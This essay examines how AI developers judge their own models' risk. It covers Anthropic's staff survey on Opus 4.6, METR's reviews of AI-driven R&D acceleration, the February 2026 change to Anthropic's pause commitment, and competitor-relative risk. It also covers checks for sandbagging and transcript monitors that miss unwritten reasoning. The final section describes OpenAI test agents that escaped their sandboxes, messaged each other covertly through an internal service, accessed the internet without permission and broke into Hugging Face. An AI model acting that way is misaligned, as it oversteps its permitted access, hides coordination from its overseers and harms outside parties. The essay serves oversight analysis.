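In May 2025, Anthropic tested Opus 4 on six research tasks, including speeding up low-level code, forecasting from time series, training a language model and writing a compiler. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* and the Opus 4.5 card, published in November 2025, include the same six tasks. The cards for all three models also include a survey of staff who had used the model, so the survey began as a supplement to the tests.

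The Opus 4.6 system card, quoted by lifearchitect (2026) in the newsletter *The Memo*, reports that by February 2026 the model had saturated most of the automated evaluations, which "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy". ASL-4 is the safety level above the one Anthropic was using. On one task, the threshold was a 100-fold speed-up of a program. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a LessWrong post, reports that Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental set of tools around it. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of an expert's work. *Over eight months of progress in two*, another LessWrong post, cites the system card for Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, which reports that the model completed two of three research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours.

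The tests were designed to rule out that a model could replace a researcher, so passing them did not show that Opus 4.6 could. A researcher also has to choose which problem to work on and notice when a result is wrong, and a task with a fixed score tests little of that. As a precaution, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, of the kind its policy required for a model over the threshold.

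Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but they take time to write, and each one may be useful for only a few months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic concluded that public benchmarks could not show how much AI was speeding up its own development, and that evidence from inside the companies would be needed.

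### The staff survey on Opus 4.6

For Opus 4.6, that evidence was mainly a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR, the independent evaluator, saw the questions and criticised the survey in its spring 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher, within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven people chose the most sceptical answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The other five gave answers that implied a higher risk, so Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they meant. It then reported that these respondents had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its published summary, Anthropic said that none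 of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

That summary was wrong about one of the five, who had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected the company to correct this.

A greater weakness is that "unlikely" covered any chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior colleague, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have published the same sentence. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", meaning below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

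The survey's wording may also have suggested an answer. Its title named ASL-4, and its introduction told staff that the survey was one of the main inputs on ruling it "out or in". The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". An unsure employee could see which answer the company expected and what would follow from a different one. This is a form of sensegiving, though perhaps unintended.

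Anthropic had a fair reason to send the follow-up messages, since people do misread survey questions. But some of the eleven may also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining today's tools instead of improved ones, and there is no report that anyone checked. Following up only on the alarming answers can't correct any that were mistakenly reassuring. METR saw summaries of the exchanges and found no sign of strong pressure, but still thought employees might feel freer to give an alarming answer in a survey than in a conversation.

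METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. However, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It also relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research. METR objected that full automation was the wrong thing to rule out, because progress could become dangerously fast even if people still chose the direction and AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis.

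### How much can sixteen answers show?

Suppose that a share *p* of all the staff would answer "yes". If *n* of them are picked at random and answer independently, the chance that every one says "no" is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the largest *p* for which this chance is at least 5%. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n* unless *n* is very small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

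| Independent answers, all "no" | 3/*n* | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 53% |
| 8 | 38% | 31% |
| 16 | 19% | 17% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

So even if all 16 people had answered "no" from the start, the survey would be compatible with one employee in six thinking the opposite. But five of the 16 had not said "no" before the follow-up, and with those initial answers the same method gives an upper bound of about 55%. Counting only the 15 people whose final answer was "no" lowers the bound to 18%. The follow-up messages to five people therefore changed the result more than anything else in the survey.

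Surveying colleagues also breaks both assumptions. A company has good reason not to choose respondents at random, because most of its staff will hardly have used a new model. Those who have are likely to be its builders or most eager users. They may know its faults best or be the most impressed by it, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess. METR asked Anthropic to describe in future what access respondents had to the model, and for how long.

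Colleagues also don't answer independently. They read the same chat channels, share the same examples of the model failing, and look to one another to judge whether a result is worrying, as Weick's theory would predict. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group of similar people and ρ measures how alike their answers are, from 0 to 1. If the 16 came from four teams of four and ρ was one third, they would count as eight independent answers. If teammates always agreed, the 16 would count as four, and the upper bound would be 53%.

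The worst problem is that the employees' opinion may be wrong, and a bigger sample would not fix that. The calculation only puts a limit on how many employees hold the opinion. METR particularly doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could judge what it might do with better tools. If everyone at the company underestimates this, a survey of all the staff would find unanimous agreement and still be misleading.

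### Feeling faster and being faster

Anthropic also had estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised productivity, which ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. Differences between jobs may explain some of this range, but a range this wide suggests that people were not all estimating the same thing.

There is experimental evidence that people judge their own speed badly. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. METR cited its experience with such trials as a reason to distrust Anthropic's survey, and a LessWrong commenter, wunan, used the result in *wunan's Shortform* to argue that staff estimates of this kind were too high. The developers were using tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is probably out of date, and in its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026)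 METR was writing about how AI accelerates developers. The finding about perception may still hold, because people can easily mistake less effort for less time.

In the autumn of 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR estimated that the company as a whole was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company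 by the same amount.

The gap between 12 and two could exist even if staff were right. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits the gain for the whole. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work that goes into a new model, while the other 45%, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The total time falls to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, so the company moves twice as fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review had already become such a bottleneck at Anthropic. Even an accurate answer from staff about how much faster they work is therefore of little use for judging how fast the company's research is moving.

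### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a different measure, a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. It applies a scale developed by Epoch AI to the company's AI research and development. At AL0 no AI is involved. At AL3 AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction from a person. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it works without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic classified its work using Slack and other internal records. Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

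The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Bloomberg's Ghaffary called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

The index covers far more work than a survey of 16 people and does not depend on anyone's impression of speed. Anthropic can also repeat it each month. But a rise from 1% to 26% does not mean that Claude contributed 26 times as much. AL3 and AL4 differ in how closely a person directs the work, so if Claude was already near the boundary in February, a modest improvement could have moved much of the work from AL3 to AL4. Staff may also have begun to supervise less closely because they trusted Claude more or because they were busy, which would raise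 the score whether or not the trust was justified.

Another difficulty is that AI is evaluating work that AI has produced, a risk Anthropic acknowledges, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model rating a task from a record the agent wrote may give the agent too much credit. The score could also change if Anthropic changes the rating model, even if the work stays the same. Having people rate a random sample of the same records would show how large these errors are.

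### Has AI doubled the pace?

When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 that September, its system card found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. This assessment is compatible with the index. If Claude had instantly done the 26% of work it led, and nothing else had changed, the work as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. If, to use invented speeds, the work Claude led went five times as fast and the 64% on which it collaborated went 1.3 times as fast, the company would move about 1.55 times as fast overall.

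METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, makes the verdict doubtful. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined data on benchmarks, computing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. The assessment is based mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in its card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

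The result also depends on the choices made in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR warned that the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

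Anthropic's threshold applies only to the speed-up that AI causes. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If both of METR's central estimates are right, progress is 100% faster and AI is responsible for 80 percentage points of that, so AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.8. This rough calculation puts Anthropic just short of its threshold, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up would put AI's part anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6. The data are not enough to determine whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and people who agree on every number could still reach different conclusions.

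METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

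Anthropic expressed more doubt in private than in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it was plausible the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators and judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. Neither the public statement nor the private estimate was false, but the public version left out the caveat that the figure might exceed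 two, and its readers had no other way to learn of it.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but thought they were the right decision. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on the company for access. For the spring review, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which it did not use. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence on this subject comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

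The evidence seems to have been hard to interpret, even with the access METR had. Much of what METR saw had several plausible readings, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. METR's view of what might slow progress changed several times during the eleven weeks. According to thezvi, the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which is some reason to think it did not just find what it was looking for.

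### When models change faster than reviews

Unlike Macrae's airline investigators, staff who assess AI models have few earlier cases to learn from, and those cases soon go out of date. METR's best evidence about Opus 4.6 was months of uneventful public use, which doesn't exist yet when a company is deciding whether to release a model. When METR's review appeared on 8 May, nine weeks after it officially began, Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview, and the review did not apply to that model.

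Comparing a new model with the last one is quicker. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed, and showed no new worrying tendencies. This is sensible when the two models are close, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over. The comparison is also of little use for the strongest models inside the company, which have no public predecessor at their level. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe a related effect in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Abilities that would have startled people a year earlier become routine so quickly that they struggle to judge how fast AI is advancing.

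Reviewers have also had less time between releases. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a LessWrong commentary, complains that Anthropic was releasing models a month or two apart and giving outside testers only days. The author would probably have approved the release after proper testing, but was not sure. A tester with a few days can run the existing evaluations, but has little time to investigate an odd result or write a new test for it.

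Companies save time by using models to make assessments. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* describes how Anthropic checked whether Opus 4.6 had deliberately done badly on its dangerous-capability tests. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded 1,000 random transcripts, and a researcher then reviewed its responses on those it had flagged. By August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor flagged roughly 100,000 of their transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person.

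People who read only the transcripts a model has flagged cannot learn what it missed, including anything the agents left out of their written reasoning. They could learn more from a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, where the rule of three does apply. If all 300 transcripts in a sample were harmless, staff could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the rest were harmful. But Anthropic's monitor flags only one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies at least 50 million transcripts a week, and 1% of 50 million is 500,000. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would require reading 300,000 transcripts, and in practice another model would read them.

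## Anthropic's change to its pause commitment in February 2026

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to build more powerful models without adequate safeguards, so its staff knew that if they judged a model dangerous enough, the company might have to stop developing it. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped that general promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said one reason was that the promise had put pressure on the company's judgement of risk.

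### The old promise and the new one

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original 2023 policy, in which Anthropic wrote that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if its safety work fell behind. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

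Anthropic put an exception to the promise in a footnote. At first the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it, saying it might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

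| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lacks adequate safeguards for a dangerous model | It does not train or deploy the model | It makes no general promise to stop, but must explain publicly why it thinks the benefits justify the risks |
| A competitor goes ahead with weaker safeguards | It may lower its own, but must then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | It makes no promise to delay. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve |
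| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | The general promise applies | It delays until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | The general promise applies | It delays until it at least matches their safeguards |

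Version 3.0 does not oblige Anthropic to delay if it lacks a significant lead and even one competitor at the same level has weak safeguards, though it may still choose to. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Now, they write, it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

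The starting point matters most when Anthropic does not know what its competitors are doing, which the company expects to happen often. Under the old policy, it would have kept its safeguards unless it believed that a competitor had gone ahead without them. Under the new policy, it need not delay unless it has good evidence about its competitors, so a lack of information now favours going ahead.

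Anthropic weakened its plans for more capable models but no safeguard already in force, and it still promises to maintain ASL-3 protections. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, for example, is now only a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic also removed the threshold for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher, in the same month that it released Opus 4.6, the model it had surveyed staff about. The remaining threshold for AI research is the twofold acceleration that Anthropic and METR were still debating that autumn. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July, kept an appendix on competitors.

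### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

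In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that thresholds had not worked as it had hoped. It had expected a model crossing one to help persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity", in which quick tests could not show whether the biological risk was low or high. By the time laboratory trials finished, more powerful models were available. Meanwhile, the American government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also feared that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. It considered defining its later safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

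In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that under Anthropic's old pause commitment he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the required safeguards ready by then except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the business so much that the effect would be similar. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore do the company great harm. He also thought it would do the public little good, because ambiguous evidence would not convince anyone else to stop. He does not think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

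Insiders rarely describe so openly how the consequences of a finding can influence the finding itself. Karnofsky had pushed for the new policy for a year, so he had reason to emphasise the old one's faults, but his admission is more believable because it is awkward for his employer. Such influence would help explain why Anthropic followed up only the alarming answers in its survey on Opus 4.6, although METR found no sign of strong pressure in the follow-up exchanges.

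### The critics' reading

Many readers thought Anthropic had broken its word. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another says people made career decisions because of it. The critics argue that a promise was never a commitment if leaders can drop it as soon as they stop thinking it wise.

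Karnofsky replies that his earlier writing on such policies discussed exceptions, and that he expected a new kind of policy to change a great deal. He says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

Karnofsky's argument about pressure implies that staff may report a danger more candidly if their finding no longer stops the work, but the finding then also does less to protect anyone. He thinks the old policy worked because everyone at Anthropic knew that the leadership had publicly backed a goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. In his view, the threat of a pause was never what made the policy effective. He credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to misuse for biological weapons, which took cooperation between many departments that had other priorities.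 That success supports the new policy less than it seems to, because the old policy made those safeguards a condition of releasing the model.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They point out that if Anthropic had retained the promise and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. But version 3.0 does not remove that incentive, because Anthropic may still use the argument to justify going ahead if the board and the trust approve.

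### How small additions become a large risk

Other companies had already begun to compare their risks with those of competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), another GovAI study, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this kind of comparison, some only by implication. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

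The comparison measures marginal risk, the amount a model adds to existing risk, rather than absolute risk, the total. Marginal risk is easier to estimate and often useful, such as when testers ask what a model adds to an internet search. It is more troubling when the baseline is another company's dangerous model. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade its regulator to let it relax safety because a competitor had killed more passengers.

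The companies set different conditions. OpenAI says it would lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a competitor had released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It would also have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. Meta counts a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this could exclude two equally dangerous models from the critical category, because either one could lead to the catastrophe without the other.

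A company that wants to relax its safeguards on these grounds has to know how capable its competitor's model is and how well the competitor protects it. Anthropic could not determine how capable even its own Opus 4 was. Such a company must also show that the total risk will not rise. For misuse, this requires that attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Accidents, such as harmful medical advice, will probably increase with the number of users, whatever competitors do.

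Suppose six companies each release a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

1 − 0.99⁶ = 5.9%

The sixth company compares a world with five such models to a world with six and finds that its model adds only 0.95 percentage points of risk. If each company releases four such models, the total risk reaches 21%, and the last release adds 0.79 points. Each addition looks slightly smaller than the one before because more of the risk is already present. The same kind of comparison misled NASA's engineers about the O-rings.

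The risks may also overlap. Suppose two companies offer models that would each give a terrorist group a 5% chance of success, and the group will use whichever it can get. The total risk is 5%, but each company can truthfully claim that its model adds nothing, because the group would otherwise use the other. If both withdrew their models, the risk would disappear. Williams and colleagues give the legal example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold them all liable.

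This arithmetic also supports part of Anthropic's case. A company that withdraws its model alone, while the terrorists can still use the other, loses business without preventing anything. But marginal risk does not measure how dangerous the whole situation has become. Version 3.0 improves on reporting only the comparison by requiring Anthropic to acknowledge when it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if the model's marginal contribution is small.

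### How incentives work without lies

Vaughan rejected the idea that NASA's managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, and incentives could affect what Anthropic's staff conclude even if none of them lied.

Incentives partly determine which dangers a company assigns staff to study, and so which it learns most about. Karnofsky says Anthropic's researchers prioritised the classifiers that block help with biological weapons largely because of the policy. Security staff concentrated on protecting model weights, and he worries that they neglected many duller improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. In version 3.0, Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, but for now the company tests only AI research, which it considers the easiest field to assess and well suited to its models' current strengths.

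The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Karnofsky says the evidence on biological risk was still ambiguous nine months after Anthropic adopted ASL-3. Even with equally honest staff looking at the same ambiguous results, a company will hold a model back if it has to prove the model is safe, and release it if it has to prove the model is dangerous.

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals that should be "ambitious but achievable". Karnofsky expects embarrassment and performance reviews to keep people working towards them. Such goals may well get more done than a distant ideal would, but the pressure to meet them also rewards people for choosing goals the company can reach. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met one of the goals by launching "moonshot" security research projects. Anthropic could control whether it launched the projects,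 but it was much less certain that they would improve security.

A safety team's opinion also changes when people leave. The best-known example is the departures from OpenAI in 2024. In 2023 OpenAI created a team to work on controlling superhuman AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike, who joined Anthropic, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI, told Fortune that the number of people there working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

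Suppose 15 of the 30 had thought the company was moving too fast, and 12 of those 15 left along with two less worried colleagues. The share of worried staff would fall from 50% to 19% without anyone changing their mind. An executive who then asked the team for its view would hear much less concern about the same evidence. The split between worried and less worried staff is invented, and Kokotajlo's figures are one former employee's estimate. His figures also describe OpenAI two years ago, so they are poor evidence of how large or independent its safety staff is now.

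One of the LessWrong critics says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, will become a billionaire if the company goes public, and that Karnofsky will too through his wife. This does not make their arguments wrong, and critics with no shares in Anthropic have accepted some of them. But much of the case for version 3.0 depends on guesses that nobody can check, such as whether a pause would have alarmed governments or just helped competitors. Someone with a large financial stake in the answer is a poor judge of such guesses, however sincere. Anthropic applies this reasoning to outside reviewers of its risk reports, who under version 3.0 may not have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Amodei could not meet that standard, but he and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the reports.

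### Can responsible employees make up an irresponsible company?

A company could in principle take a risk that most of its staff would reject. Each employee sees only part of the work. An employee who refuses a task may expect the company to give it to a less careful colleague, and one who resigns gives up any influence over the next decision. Each can therefore reasonably conclude that they do more good by staying, much as each company concludes that its own model adds little risk. If the most worried employees leave one at a time, the company loses their judgement without ever having to respond to them as a group.

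The argument is strongest where staff do not know what their colleagues know or cannot speak freely. In 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put at risk the shares of people who refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI withdrew the threat after reporters exposed the agreements. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with most of its staff, accepts anonymous complaints about breaches of the policy, and promises not to use contracts to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. These measures should make it easier for employees to act together. But the complaints procedure covers only breaches, and since February, going ahead without adequate safeguards often does not breach the policy.

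The argument also depends on employees disagreeing with what their company is doing. Many of Anthropic's staff may sincerely believe that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading AI developers. If so, they agree with the company, and the question is whether they are right. They may be, but the belief is also convenient for them, because it lets them keep interesting, well-paid work.

Employees' statements to outsiders about the old policy are a more modest but better-supported example. Employees who said the policy bound the company probably believed it, but their assurances were unreliable because only the board could keep or drop the promise. Outsiders who trust a company's employees still need to ask who can overrule them.

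### Honest updating or convenient reinterpretation?

Outsiders can check whether Anthropic's reasons for the change were new, even though they cannot see what its leaders were thinking. People who learn something surprising should change their minds, but if they could have predicted the reason years earlier, they should have allowed for it when they made the promise.

By that standard, Anthropic's reasons are mixed. Nobody could have been sure in 2023 that models would stay in the zone of ambiguity for so long, so this looks like a real discovery. The competition was foreseeable, and Anthropic had allowed for an extreme form of it in the original exception. Karnofsky admits that the lack of regulation was not recent news. He also says he already thought, when he first promoted such policies, that protecting model weights from states would be unachievable if powerful AI came soon. He began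 pushing for the change in February 2025. Three months later, Anthropic published version 2.2 with the promise still in it. Internal debate takes time, but readers could not have known that one of the main people working on the policy wanted to drop its best-known commitment.

The direction of Anthropic's revisions also matters, because if it had simply been learning, some surprises should have led it to tighten its limits and others to loosen them. In the first version of its safety policy, it promised to design tests for the warning signs of ASL-4 before training a model that needed ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that it later dropped this promise. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception for competitors and doubled the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter period had left staff too little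 time to improve their methods. In May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4 under ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the few employees capable of such a theft hardly affected the risk.

Anthropic also tightened the policy. In 2024 it added a threshold for AI research and required internal criticism of its assessments. In 2025 it added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes. Version 3.0 introduced regular risk reports, which also cover some models used only inside the company. Each change has a plausible explanation, but overall Anthropic has mostly added duties to test, report and consult, and has mostly loosened the rules that could stop it from building or selling a model. Commercial pressure would also produce this pattern, because reporting costs much less than stopping.

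A company is more believable when it sometimes reaches conclusions that go against its own interests. Anthropic did so when it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 on ambiguous evidence, although by its own account the burden was reasonable. The temporary halts to some training that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 are stronger evidence, because they delayed work the companies wanted to do. But Karnofsky does not believe that a policy like this one would make any leading company pause unilaterally for long. If he is right, the old promise gave little protection, and critics of the change lost less than they thought. It would also mean that Anthropic had let people rely on a promise it was unlikely to keep.

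So the argument for the change looks sincere, though Anthropic's leaders had strong reasons to find it convincing. It also implies that if fear of a forced pause was distorting the company's judgement, its risk reports should now be more candid, which outsiders can check. The August 2026 report is not encouraging, because its public version left out Anthropic's private admission that AI might already have doubled the pace of the company's research. Under version 3.0, a finding of "doubled" would still have had consequences, including outside review of a heavily redacted report and a possible delay if Anthropic had a clear lead. One omission cannot settle whether the pressure has gone. Anthropic would make a much better case that it has by publishing a report that rated the risk from one of its best-selling models as high.

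## OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

Karnofsky worried that staff would hesitate to call a model dangerous if the finding might stop the company's work. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the problem arose a step earlier, in recognizing the danger. Staff saw signs of it three times in under six weeks, but nobody who could stop the work seems to have understood what the signs meant. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment, coordinated through messages they weren't allowed to exchange, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

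The main sources are two accounts that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, a technical report and the shorter *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI wrote both under legal pressure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. OpenAI published extracts from the agents' written reasoning about whether to attack Hugging Face, but nothing that its employees wrote to one another, so readers can't follow any engineer's reasoning about whether to let the test continue.

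### Late May: an unnamed team sees the messages

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what the agents can reach. Most are meant to work alone, and many have no internet access. They could install software through an internal service called Artifactory, where some began leaving notes for one another in May. In *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*, Bloomberg's Eastland reports that the first message came from an agent stuck on a task it could not complete. In one such task, OpenAI's staff "accidentally forgot" to upload a file the agent needed.

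Around 26 May, according to the technical report, "an internal team" saw an agent using this improvised message board and other cases of agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI has not disclosed which team this was, how it interpreted the activity or whom it told. The team may have thought the activity was a fault in the training setup, or told a manager who did not pass it on. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the board in early July.

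On paper, staff had a formal way to report such things. On 28 May OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on detecting, triaging and investigating critical safety incidents. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes the response plan behind it, which let employees flag possible incidents themselves. It is unclear whether anyone on the team considered an agent leaving notes to be a critical safety incident.

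### 27 June: an alert with an explanation

A month later, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual probing of its research network. On-call responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They linked the probing to agents that were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. They advised that the evaluation could continue.

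OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. A likely one is that they expected a hacking test to produce hacking. Once they knew where the probing came from, they had an explanation for the alert, and Weick's theory predicts that people stop searching when they have an explanation. One of Macrae's airline investigators might have asked how agents that should have been working alone had come to exchange messages.

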